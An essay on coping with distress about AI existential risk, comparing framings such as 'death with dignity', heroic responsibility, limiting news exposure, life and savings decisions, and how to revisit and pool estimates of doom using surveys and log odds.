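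People can also interpret the same image in opposite ways. In an interview with Rodriguez, Spencer Greenberg also imagines a patient who is probably dying, but his patient accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. Someone who thinks of a dying patient this way may not find "death with dignity" passive.

### Betting on one convenient assumption

People who expect doom can talk themselves into a bad plan with an argument like this: "My plan works only if governments pause AI development for ten years. If they don't, we're all dead anyway. So I may as well assume they will." The argument is tempting because it makes the evidence against the plan seem irrelevant.

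Planning as if a hopeful assumption were true makes sense only if nothing else could help in the worlds where it is false, and people rarely check whether this is true. Yudkowsky adds that they seldom stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a situation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and will be badly prepared for the other 999 cases. Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because people faced the situation as it was and were ready when something unexpectedly went right. He also thinks desperate schemes often do harm because their inventors have stopped listening to objections.

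Ladish acknowledges that talk of outs can encourage this mistake. But he thinks that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that it is reasonable to work on one of them while doubting the others will happen. An engineer could work on a safety method that would take ten years even if she thinks a ten-year pause is unlikely. She would be making the mistake if she stopped following news about the pause or spent her retirement savings as if governments had already agreed to it.

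### A sad forecast does not oblige anyone to be sad

One reader of Yudkowsky's dignity essay objected that trying to help humanity die with dignity felt like giving up, however dignity was defined. An alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout quoted the comment with approval and wrote a longer reply. In their list of mental-health resources for people worried about alignment, Scammell and DivineMango (2022) put TurnTrout's reply under "determination" and Yudkowsky's essay under "wellbeing".

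TurnTrout thinks people who expect a bad ending start to behave like characters in a tragedy, losing heart and drifting apart because that is what happens in such stories. But no theorem about ideal agents implies that someone with a bleak forecast has to be glum. Feelings are distinct from beliefs, so a person can expect the worst and still feel strong. Much of what is worth doing, such as learning useful skills, making close friends and building good institutions, also makes sense whether the chance of survival is 5% or 95%.

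TurnTrout also objects that people who aim for a dignified attempt may stop trying too soon. If your mother were starving inside a locked vault and you didn't know how to break in, you might stop once you had done something respectable, whereas you would keep looking for a way in if your goal were to get her out. Similarly, someone who only wants to have tried to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and stop there.

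Ruby answers that the two searches differ only if you are bad at making dignified plans. When Ruby's wife had cancer, Ruby did many things so that, if she died, Ruby wouldn't later think of something else that might have helped. She recovered. This motive is close to what Yudkowsky means by dignity, and it made Ruby try harder. Ruby also finds TurnTrout's tone a little like denial, and suggests that people with this attitude spend some time facing their estimate of doom before they return to the fight.

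TurnTrout's argument is most useful to people who feel guilty about being happy. A student can understand a frightening announcement and still enjoy a party that week. The argument helps less when someone wants to feel better and can't, because knowing that sadness is optional doesn't make it go away.

### Judging oneself by effort

Duncan Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay* (2023) bases success on something a person can control. Sabien thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve. He draws on his frequent advice to middle-school pupils not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head. A boy who can't feel settled until his parents admit they were unfair may wait forever, because they may be stubborn, but he can choose to count something else as a victory.

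Sabien then borrows what he calls an obscure model of psychology, in which people feel all right only while they have a plan and expect it to succeed. If the plan depends on being alive in thirty years, news about AI can wreck it. He therefore defines success as having done the best he could throughout, with what he had and where he was. Human extinction would still be a terrible loss, but it couldn't make this plan fail.

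He adds that the past keeps its value even when things end badly. When the Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, they reversed most of the progress women had made, but they did not undo the nearly twenty years in which many girls had gone to school and lived better lives. A teacher who expects a catastrophe can think about this year's pupils in the same way.

Sabien compares his approach to that of the Stoics, a school of philosophers in ancient Greece and Rome. The *Handbook* of Epictetus opens by separating what is up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from what isn't, such as our property and reputation. In one of Cicero's dialogues, a Stoic speaker gives the example of an archer, whose task is to do everything possible to shoot straight, whether or not the arrow hits the target. The archer still has to care where the target is, or there would be no reason to aim. Sabien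 doesn't go as far as the strict Stoics, who held that losing one's health or even one's children is not truly bad.

Logan Strohl, whose remark about grief and giving up influenced Arnold, commented on *A Way To Be Okay* that changing one's victory condition seemed to leave too much room for self-deception. Strohl compared it to a story by the philosopher Kierkegaard in which a young man loves a princess he can never marry. A shallow man would decide that he hadn't really wanted her, while the "knight of infinite resignation" gives up hope of marrying her but continues to love her. Sabien partly conceded the point and added to the essay that he might be wrong, and that people should perhaps be ready to become such knights.

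The two views are compatible if people separate what they want from how they judge themselves. A mother can want her children to grow up, as much as she ever did, and still judge herself by whether she did what she could. She would be deceiving herself only if she told herself that doing her best was all she had ever wanted.

The standard can also hurt perfectionists, who can always think of an hour they might have used better. Sabien replies that a person's best means what they could realistically have done, so they haven't failed by missing an option they never really had. He also notes that many people need the opposite lesson, because they have more control than they think.

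### Guilt and heroic responsibility

*Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, is for people who use guilt to make themselves work. According to Scammell and DivineMango, it has helped many people on LessWrong, and not only with guilt. Soares seems at first to disagree with Sabien, because he thinks what counts in the end is what happens, not what people did. But he concludes from this that guilt is no use once someone has learned from a mistake. All they can do then is choose the available action most likely to lead to a good future.

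Suppose a man feels guilty because he spent Sunday at the beach instead of writing to a regulator about AI. If he needed the rest, he has nothing to make up for. If he was avoiding the letter, he can write it on Monday, and feeling bad until then won't make the letter better. Soares also tries to use despair, which he takes as a sign that something is worth saving. Soares accepts that he may lose, and no longer needs to know that his actions were acceptable.

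The ideal of heroic responsibility, which Yudkowsky popularized in his Harry Potter fan fiction, is much more demanding. A person who takes heroic responsibility for a problem is answerable for whether it gets solved, even after doing their share or telling someone in charge. Scammell and DivineMango think this kind of writing can help people start acting when they feel helpless, but warn that people who already feel overburdened may crumble under it.

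Heroic responsibility works better as an ideal for small problems. If a nurse notices a dangerous prescription and her first message gets no answer, it means she keeps calling until someone corrects it, and then she can go home. No individual can finish the job of preventing human extinction in this way or control the result. Someone who takes the ideal literally will therefore fail every day, however hard they work, and can never justify an evening off. They would do better to apply it to a task they can complete, such as making sure a safety report reaches the person who decides whether to release a model.

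### After a failed project

Suppose a researcher has spent two years on a tool that detects when an AI model is lying. It worked on older models, but she discovers that it fails on the newest one, which the company is going to release anyway.

If she judges herself by log odds, her work counts only if it changed humanity's chances. One reader in a related discussion insisted that people earn no dignity just for trying. By that rule, she may have earned nothing for the tool, although publishing the failure could earn her a little if it saves another team from repeating it. Yudkowsky gives more credit for effort in his examples than in his formula. He thinks humanity dies with more dignity if people made a heroic effort to build a warning system and it failed because the newest models used a slightly different format. She can take some comfort from that, but she can't calculate how much dignity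 she has earned.

Playing to outs gives her something to do next. She can ask which approaches might still work and whether any of them could use what she has learned. The danger is that she thought of the tool as humanity's only out and now feels forced to believe the next version will succeed. By TurnTrout's argument, it is fine for her to enjoy the weekend, and she hasn't done anything wrong if she spends it crying instead.

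Sabien would have her ask whether she did her best with what she knew. If she tested the tool honestly, she did well at the part she controlled. If she put off the decisive test for six months because she feared the result, she will find less comfort in this question, but she can run the test earlier next time. She can't decide whether to abandon the tool by judging her effort alone. She could work just as hard for two more years and achieve nothing, so doing her best has to include checking whether the work is useful.

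She may also feel guilty, especially if her research helped the company improve its models. Yudkowsky has regrets like this because he spent his teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He reviewed his mistakes and changed how he worked, but chose not to centre his life on remorse. Soares would give her similar advice. If she took heroic responsibility literally, she would also blame herself for the release, though the decision wasn't hers. That might push her to raise the problem with a regulator, which could be worth doing, or it might just keep her awake.

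Most people distressed by AI risk don't have research projects. A retired nurse, for example, can't tell whether a letter to her member of parliament raised humanity's chances, and she may have no outs to play to. She can still ask whether she did what she reasonably could, which may be writing one letter and making a donation.

### The evidence for these framings

Yudkowsky, Ladish, TurnTrout and Sabien all argue from their own experience, and none of them cites a study that tested these framings. Their readers' reports conflict. One found it healthy, and a more joyful way to live, to stop having to believe that a plan would work, but another replied that this didn't ring true for them. The colleague who had explained which parts were jokes liked both the essay and the furious reply to it, and advised people to try different framings and keep whichever worked.

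That is sensible advice, but low moods often lift on their own, so it helps to try a framing for several weeks before judging it and to look at more than mood. If someone feels inspired by the idea of playing to outs but has stopped sleeping and no longer listens to criticism of their plan, the framing isn't working.

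## Thinking about AI risk less and living an ordinary life

People often advise those frightened by AI to stop reading about it, but that advice can mean several things. A woman might mute the AI accounts on her phone, keep the subject out of family dinners, or leave the room whenever a colleague mentions a new model. All three make her think about AI less, but leaving the room may make her more afraid over time.

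A person who mutes accounts so that she sees only as much AI news as she needs is limiting her exposure. If she doesn't think about AI risk at dinner but still believes in it, she is compartmentalizing. If she leaves the room because the subject frightens her, and would leave even if she needed the information, she is avoiding it. Other people can't always tell which she is doing. For example, someone who won't read a book about extinction at bedtime has set a limit if she could read it on Saturday morning, but is avoiding the subject if she has to hide the book so that she never sees the cover.

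Avoidance can keep anxiety going because it brings quick relief. Someone who leaves the room when AI risk comes up feels better right away, so she leaves a little sooner next time. She never finds out whether the fear would have faded if she had stayed, and the subject remains just as frightening.

Checking the news can trap people in a similar way. According to *Impact of Media-Induced Uncertainty on Mental Health*, a 2025 review, people who feel uncertain tend to check more and seek reassurance, and heavy media use then prolongs their stress. The review also reports that avoiding news can improve wellbeing, so staying away from it isn't harmful in itself. Someone who enjoys a month without news needn't worry, as long as they could read an article about AI if their job required it.

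### Thinking as a way to escape fear

Valentine, a LessWrong writer, argued in his late 2022 essay "Here's the exit" that people can also avoid their fear by thinking about AI all the time. He wrote it for readers who wanted to stop being terrified and didn't know how. His own worst period, in 2015 and 2016, ended in a breakdown and a brush with suicide.

In Valentine's account, a person starts with a painful feeling in the body that they can't stand. Thinking hard about timelines and strategy distracts them from it. The distraction brings relief but doesn't address the cause, so the feeling returns and they think harder. He calls this cycle an addiction. He accepts that AI risk is real and that the arguments for it may be correct, but he thinks many people use those arguments to avoid feeling afraid.

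He suggests that people whose hearts are pounding ask whether anything they do in the next few minutes will decide whether they live. If not, their bodies are responding to a danger that isn't immediate. He recommends pausing whenever thoughts about AI return, noticing the feet and the breath for a few seconds, and then carrying on. He advises doing this kindly and a little at a time, because trying to face all the fear at once may be overwhelming.

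Some readers recognised themselves, including one who had spent years brooding on AI strategy as an escape and made progress on the problem only after learning to stop. Another reader knew two people whose panic about the environment seemed to disguise ordinary anxiety, and who therefore never thought of seeing a doctor. Others felt nothing like this but still expected AI to wipe out humanity.

Critics objected most to Valentine's claim that people can't usefully work on AI until they are "sober". One reader answered that almost all good work in history was probably done by people who were still coming to terms with their feelings. Others warned that working through trauma can become as endless as worrying about AI. Valentine replied that he was asking people only to end this one pattern, or at least learn to catch it in time, not to heal completely. In *A collection of approaches to confronting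 doom, and my thoughts on them*, Ruby also doubts that people must overcome bad feelings before they can be productive, but likes the practical advice.

Another reader questioned the test by imagining a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless he opens a five-digit combination lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one second each would take about 28 hours. No single minute determines whether he lives, but he should still hurry. Someone replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help him turn the dials. That seems right about panic, but he still needs enough fear to start trying combinations.

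Valentine also says that the need to hear an answer about the real AI problem comes from the addiction. This makes his theory very hard to argue with, because he can treat any objection as a symptom. A mother who is afraid because she loves her children and believes the forecast cannot prove to him that this is the reason. His idea is more useful when people apply it to themselves, for example by asking after an hour of reading about timelines whether they learned something they can use or just felt less awful for that hour.

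### The slow world and the atomic age

In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah, who writes the blog Longer Ramblings, describes living in two worlds. In the Fast World, AI will transform everything within a few years. In the Slow World, she has plenty of time and can let the odd day slip by. She can stand the Fast World for minutes or hours before her mind snaps back to the Slow World. She thinks people who work on AI risk should keep the Fast World for their work and live the rest of their lives in the Slow World.

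Sarah's main reason is other people. Being happy for a friend who gets engaged means imagining decades of marriage, and she doesn't want to be silently counting down the time left. She also fears coming to pity everyone else, as if commuters and schoolchildren were swimmers who can't see the tsunami. That is an arrogant way to see them, and it will look worse if the forecast is wrong. People who think time is short may also spend, drink or choose partners in ways they regret. She also prefers a slow life, with three cups of coffee in bed on a Sunday and the same television programmes again.

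Sarah calls this denial and says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. Most people wouldn't have to go that far, because someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% can picture the couple's decades together without pretending. It is mainly people who are nearly certain of doom who would have to pretend, and even they could enjoy the wedding, since the couple are happy that day whatever happens later.

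Sarah found support in C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". According to the excerpt in *C.S. Lewis' Advice for How to Live as a Christian*, Lewis was tempted to answer that people should live under the threat of the bomb as they would have lived when plague came to London almost every year, or as they already lived with cancer and air raids. If the bomb came, he wanted people to be working, bathing the children or playing darts with friends, not huddled together thinking about bombs.

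Clara Collier read from Lewis's essay at the Bay Area Secular Solstice in December 2022, and Scammell and DivineMango remember the reading as beautiful and harrowing. The version they print leaves out "praying" from Lewis's list of sensible things to do. Prayer mattered to Lewis, who goes on to argue that if nature is all there is, every story ends in nothing anyway.

Ruby thinks the famous passage in Lewis's essay is good and much of the rest is awful. Lewis treats the bomb as something ordinary people can do nothing about, whereas Ruby thinks citizens of a democracy can at least lobby governments and companies over AI. Lewis also reminds readers that they were always going to die, but losing decades of life is still a loss. The comparison with plague also has a weakness, since people who died of plague could expect others to carry on after them. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby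 grieves that extinction takes away even that comfort.

These objections aren't reasons to give up ordinary pleasures like darts. Someone can write to a minister about AI in the afternoon and go to the pub in the evening, and Lewis's list of ordinary activities includes work.

### Ruby's rule against looking away

Ruby refuses to cope by avoiding thoughts of doom. He asks whether someone who believes that everyone is in danger but never thinks about it is any better off than someone who doesn't believe it. He objects to comforting distractions for the same reason.

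He doesn't try to think about doom every minute, and he recommends hobbies and playful thinking because people who think only about urgent goals miss things. But he believes most of humanity thinks about doom far too little, so he would rather think about it too much than too little. He expects this to hurt him a bit and hopes it is good for the planet.

That choice makes more sense for Ruby, a retired nurse, than for most people. If governments give AI too little attention, her lying awake doesn't change that. Her attention helps only when it leads to action, such as writing a letter or voting, and an hour a month may be enough for that.

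Ruby first cites Sarah's approach as one that breaks his rule. When he discusses it at length, he is less sure, because he doesn't object to putting feelings aside for a while. He still wants people to keep the short forecast in mind as they work out how to value a friendship that may not last long, rather than escape into the Slow World.

Suppose a man checks AI news forty times a day. Ruby wouldn't approve, even though he isn't looking away from AI risk, because the checking is a compulsion. In the exposure therapy Ruby recommends, the man would let himself feel the dread without picking up the phone. Valentine would have him pause at the same moment and feel his feet on the floor. Sarah could let him spend half an hour in the Fast World after work and the rest of the evening out of it. Low, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests relying on a few trusted sources, reading summaries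 instead of checking constantly, and focusing on subjects the reader can act on.

So he might read one weekly summary and otherwise not act on the urge to check. Sarah and Ruby would probably both accept that, though Sarah would be happier if he forgot about AI altogether on Saturday. He would be replacing one problem with another if he stopped checking but started leaving the room whenever anyone mentioned AI.

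### Experiments on cutting back

Researchers have tested breaks from social media and smartphones, but not from AI news. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial that randomly assigned people to give up their smartphones for a week, use them an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both changes reduced anxiety and depression compared with usual use. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and steadier in people who had only cut down. This favours cutting down over stopping completely, although participants reported their own phone use, which people estimate poorly.

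In a later trial, researchers asked 467 adults aged 18 to 74 to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, with one group starting at once and the other waiting. KQED reported that 91% felt better after the break, and that mental health and sustained attention improved. But only 119 people, about a quarter, kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Blocking mobile phone internet for two weeks may boost mood, mental health*. These participants improved more than the others, but their mental health was already better at the start. In the group that started first, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 afterwards.

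A weaker experiment made headlines in November 2025. HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025) reports that 295 people aged 18 to 24 cut their social media use from just under two hours a day to about half an hour for a week, and received $150 for taking part. Their anxiety, depression and sleep problems eased, most of all in those with worse depression. The experiment had no control group, as Newser's *Brief Social Media 'Detox' Can Improve Mental Health* points out, so participants may have felt better because they expected to. They had also chosen to take the break, while about a fifth of the people invited declined.

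Larger bodies of evidence suggest that limiting social media has a small benefit at most. In the largest randomised experiment, people who quit Facebook or Instagram for the five weeks before the 2020 American election did modestly better on a combined index of happiness, anxiety and depression. A meta-analysis cited in Michigan Public's *A short social media detox improves mental health, a study shows* (2025) linked limits on social media to higher wellbeing, but broader reviews mentioned in Newser found little or no effect.

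Breaks from digital media may also work better when people choose them for themselves. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Digital media breaks can improve well-being* (2026) reports that people felt more energetic and more connected to others when they were offline more than usual, but that outside pressure to unplug can backfire. A worried spouse would therefore do better to suggest a break than to take the phone away.

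None of this shows that following less AI news relieves distress about AI risk. Someone who is afraid because of what they believe about AI will still believe it after a week offline. A trial week takes little effort, though, and people who sleep better during it learn that the news may have been affecting their sleep.

### Savings, children and education

People who expect transformative AI within ten years also have to decide what to do about pensions, children and degrees. In *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much*, Justis argues that most of them should change their plans little. Justis divides a 10% estimate of the risk by five, because long-range forecasts usually miss something important and people have always been receptive to the idea that the end is near. Justis then treats the remaining 2% like other small risks of something horrible, which people accept when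 they have children or plan a career.

Justis shows why a low AI risk should change little about how people live, but not what to do if the risk is high. Scammell and DivineMango think the argument no longer holds once the risk reaches about 40%.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks catastrophe is very likely, but in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* he still recommends preparing for a normal life. A normal future could happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will be anxious about that too. Living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, but even people with very short timelines expect to live for years, long enough to face the consequences of debts and neglected friendships.

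He therefore tells readers to keep saving, mostly as they would have anyway. Saving for retirement in the United States doesn't lock the money away completely, since someone who needs it early can usually empty the account for a 10% penalty plus tax. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage. A borrower who intends to repay in 2033 if the world is still here has to start preparing now, and so gains little from the loan.

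Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement, Wilkins reported in October in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a compromise in which people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who would normally save $500 a month and puts the chance at 60% would save $300. They would have $200 more to spend each month now, but 40% less to live on in retirement if transformative AI doesn't arrive. The rule also doesn't account for the possibility that AI changes everything and people still need money.

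Optimists can reach the same conclusion as Soares. Elon Musk predicted that AI would create so much wealth that people needn't save. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, rejects this claim, arguing that AI can't suspend the laws of economics. One person quoted in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* still saves, but spends more freely and throws more parties. Their expected timeline had shortened by about twenty years within months, which felt like a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, and antidepressants helped.

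Having children is harder to compromise on. Zvi is in favor, because he thinks children make life better even if the world then ends, and he would rather exist briefly than not at all. But someone who thinks it wrong to create a person who will probably die young could reasonably decide against it if their P(doom) is very high. If it is only 2%, they would have to explain why that risk rules out having children when the other dangers a child faces do not.

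Parents have to decide what to tell their children about the risk. Zvi wouldn't hide it from his, but he sees no use in stressing that they may not grow up. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise wonders whether she should be raising hers differently, but she mostly pictures them having better phones, going to college and getting jobs.

Advice for students is the least settled. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) reported an August 2026 survey in which nearly one in three American college students were changing their career plans because of AI, though mostly because they were worried about jobs. Boaz Barak, a professor who also works on alignment at an AI company, tried to reassure young readers in *You will be OK*. He advises them to take sensible precautions and then live day to day as if things will turn out well, because they can't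 control the futures in which everyone dies.

A reader who works at MIRI replied that young people were reacting to the uncertainty itself. They can't prepare for every possible economy, and they can't rely on expert advice because the experts disagree. Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of what worries people, and perhaps not the most important part. A student who accepts his assumption has a reason not to give up but still has no guidance on what to study.

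Low recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman, after working on the atomic bomb, saw people building a bridge and thought they were crazy to bother. Almost forty years later he was glad they had gone ahead. The story shows how much a society would lose if everyone stopped building because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong, though it doesn't prove the pessimists wrong about AI.

A student with one year left of a nursing degree gives up little by finishing it, and would be badly off without it if the future turns out to be normal. Short timelines matter more to someone about to begin ten years of training that they expect to hate and would do only for the salary at the end. Low suggests reviewing career plans more often than usual, but at set times, because people who question their direction every day do their current work badly. The nursing student could schedule her next review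 for after her exams and study until then.

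## Re-examining one's own estimate of doom

A content writer who posts as bethhw asked the Effective Altruism Forum for help with her fear of AI. She had first worried that ChatGPT would take her job, but after reading about the subject she soon worried that AI would kill her. In *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* (2023), she describes spending a month searching articles for the words "most experts believe" and never finding them. By then she was using every free moment to look up the P(doom) of anyone who sounded vaguely credible. She compares the experience to getting diagnoses from about 30 different doctors, because some people expected everyone to die within three years and others saw nothing to worry about.

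One person with a master's degree in machine learning replied that they expected the world to carry on much as before, only faster, and thought pessimists made each other more extreme by spending so much time together. Another reader, who knew the arguments and remained unpersuaded, compared her question to asking a Bible study group for help with doubts about God and thoughts of hell. People who join the forum tend to find such arguments persuasive. In this reader's experience, the pessimists found different arguments convincing but had no hidden knowledge. Someone else thought that 30 conflicting diagnoses showed how confused everyone was, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions of either safety or doom.

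Other, more practical replies suggested that she do her research at a fixed time each day, or swap her general dread for narrower questions, such as whether governments will require safety tests. One reader warned her about relying on famous names. The philosopher William MacAskill had once put the total existential risk this century at about 20%, then lowered it to under 1%, and the first figure had almost pushed this reader into changing careers. bethhw thanked everyone and said the replies had helped her think, but she didn't say whether she had stopped searching.

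### Revising an estimate or looking for comfort

bethhw wanted to know the truth, and she also wanted to feel better. A person who only wants the truth can stop reading once new articles no longer change their mind. A person who reads for comfort has to start again whenever the comfort wears off.

People revise an estimate honestly when they would accept evidence pointing either way. In *Convince me that humanity is as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky*, a reader frightened by the mood on LessWrong in 2022 listed the assumptions behind the pessimists' case so that people could argue about them one at a time. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, the writer looked for faults in their own thinking and noticed that "self-driving car" made them imagine a driver with good intentions, while "pre-driven car", a name for the same machine, did not. After finding this and two other biases, they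 became much more sceptical of AI risk.

Motivated reasoning means examining evidence less carefully when it supports the conclusion one wants. Suppose a frightened man reads Klainerman's (2026) argument in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that AI has not shown it can keep improving itself without human direction. He feels better and stops reading, though he would have looked for a rebuttal if an equally good essay had frightened him. Motivated reasoning can also raise an estimate, for example in someone who gave up a career to work on AI risk and would feel foolish if the danger were small.

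Reassurance seeking means repeatedly looking for information or opinions to relieve anxiety, though the relief soon fades. In 1997, Lucock and colleagues showed this pattern in patients whose doctors had just told them that a stomach examination had found nothing serious. The patients' worry dropped at once, but it had risen again by the next day in those who were generally anxious about their health, while the others stayed calm.

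Chatbots make it easy to seek reassurance at any hour. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published surveys, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. Getting the same answer from several chatbots isn't the same as consulting several independent experts.

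It helps to decide beforehand what to read and when to stop. For example, bethhw might have spent two Saturday mornings reading the best case on each side, written down a range with her reasons, and set a date six months later to revisit it. If she wanted to check before then, she could ask whether anything had happened that affected her reasons.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the figures that reached the public in September 2026 were 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. They came from individual researchers, whose estimates differ enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings first frightened bethhw, is listed at 10–20%.

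Surveys and forecasting panels better show what larger groups think. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a 2022 tournament, known as the XPT, in which forecasts came from subject experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. A survey of AI researchers followed in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel of experts made in May and June 2026 for two scenarios, one in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of the audience at a Harvard event.

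| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% |
| Subject experts, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow AI progress | By 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
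| AI experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | By 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 10% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same question as the AI researchers | About 50% |

The 2026 panel's figures are for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, not for extinction. Such a catastrophe would leave most of humanity alive, so the same experts should give extinction a lower probability. The medians also don't show how much respondents disagreed. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and that a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

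Much of the variation between surveys comes from how they define a catastrophe. The experts on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if things carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A frightened reader who sees only the headline may mistake this result for a forecast of extinction.

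People who repeat an estimate sometimes get its deadline wrong too. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes this and objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. She then gives the deadline as 2030, which is several years too early.

The wording of a question can change people's estimates even when the outcome stays the same. Some researchers in the 2023 survey answered a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the general question, although losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

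Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that asking about extinction at all skews the answers. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and the answers showed little sign of concern about extinction. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation.

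Survey results also depend on who answers. People who go to a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than people who stay at home, which may explain much of the Harvard audience's 50%. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, calculates in its *FAQ* that the median would have been 5% even if the people who dropped out had been the least worried. The calculation doesn't cover researchers who ignored the invitation.

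Opinion may also have moved since 2023. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That shows unease, but it can't be converted into a P(doom).

### Averaging other people's estimates

Someone who trusts several people who disagree might average their estimates. Suppose bethhw trusts two people equally, one at 90% and the other at 5%. The ordinary average is 47.5%. Many forecasters prefer to average log odds, the scale on which Yudkowsky measures dignity, because an ordinary average takes almost no notice of the difference between 1% and 0.1%:

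odds for 90% = 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9

odds for 5% = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

average log odds = (ln 9 + ln 0.053) ÷ 2 ≈ (2.20 − 2.94) ÷ 2 = −0.37

pooled odds = e^(−0.37) ≈ 0.69

pooled probability = 0.69 ÷ 1.69 ≈ 41%

The pooled figure depends heavily on whom she includes. Adding another person at 5% lowers it to about 23%, adding another at 90% instead raises it to about 62%, and adding a superforecaster at 1% lowers it to about 14%. She learns nothing new about AI in any of these cases. Some of the researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0%, and including even one of those answers would make the calculation impossible, because zero has no logarithm.

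Giving everyone equal weight also assumes that they reached their views independently. If ten forum members got their pessimism from Yudkowsky, counting all ten means counting his view ten times, and the same goes for ten sceptics who follow one professor. A commenter on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* thought that Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism wouldn't shift any sensible average of expert opinion sharply towards doom, and attributed much of the gloom on LessWrong to his influence there. Another commenter distrusted their own alarm because they noticed that reading the right blogs could probably have made them just as worried about hyperinflation.

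Revising an estimate may not change how a person feels. Someone who goes from 90% to 41% still thinks there is a horrifying chance that everyone will die, and someone who goes from 5% to 41% by the same calculation ends up eight times as pessimistic. In the discussion under *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, one participant couldn't justify an estimate above 90–95%, but odds of nine to one already felt like "that's what's happening". That participant would hardly have noticed a change from 99% to 90%, even though it makes survival ten times as likely.

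### Car crashes, opioids and cancer

In *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much*, Justis starts from Toby Ord's estimate that AI has about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, though Ord thinks the figure could be 3% or 30%. Justis cuts the 10% to 2% and compares that risk with Americans' lifetime risks of dying in a car crash (about 1%), from an opioid overdose (about 1.5%) and from cancer (about 14%). Justis knew a couple of people who died of overdoses. Their parents seemed normal and could probably have done little to prevent it. They would have been right to think it could happen to their child, but Justis doesn't think it would have been reasonable for them to worry about it when deciding whether to have children.

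The comparison is fair for someone who puts the risk of doom at 2%. It doesn't help someone who puts it at 50%, which is 50 times the risk from car crashes and more than three times the risk from cancer. Dividing that estimate by five, as Justis does, gives 10%, but dividing their 50% chance of survival by five also gives 10%, and the two have to add up to 100%. Justis admits that the discount can't apply to every outcome. It suits a specific, surprising event when the alternative is that life goes on as usual, and someone at 50% no longer thinks of doom as the surprising outcome.

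A 50% risk spread evenly over 20 years comes to about 3.4% a year, which is roughly an American man's risk of dying in his mid-seventies. Many men that age are happy, see friends and plant bulbs for the spring, though they plan their lives differently from men of thirty.

### Gloomy moods and gloomy forecasts

Justis's estimate of doom feels higher at three in the morning, after two hours on LessWrong, than at eleven on a sunny morning after coffee. Ruby warns that depression makes forecasts gloomier, and thinks expecting doom can also make people depressed. Ruby advises trying hard to keep beliefs accurate while depressed, and continuing to sleep, eat well and see people.

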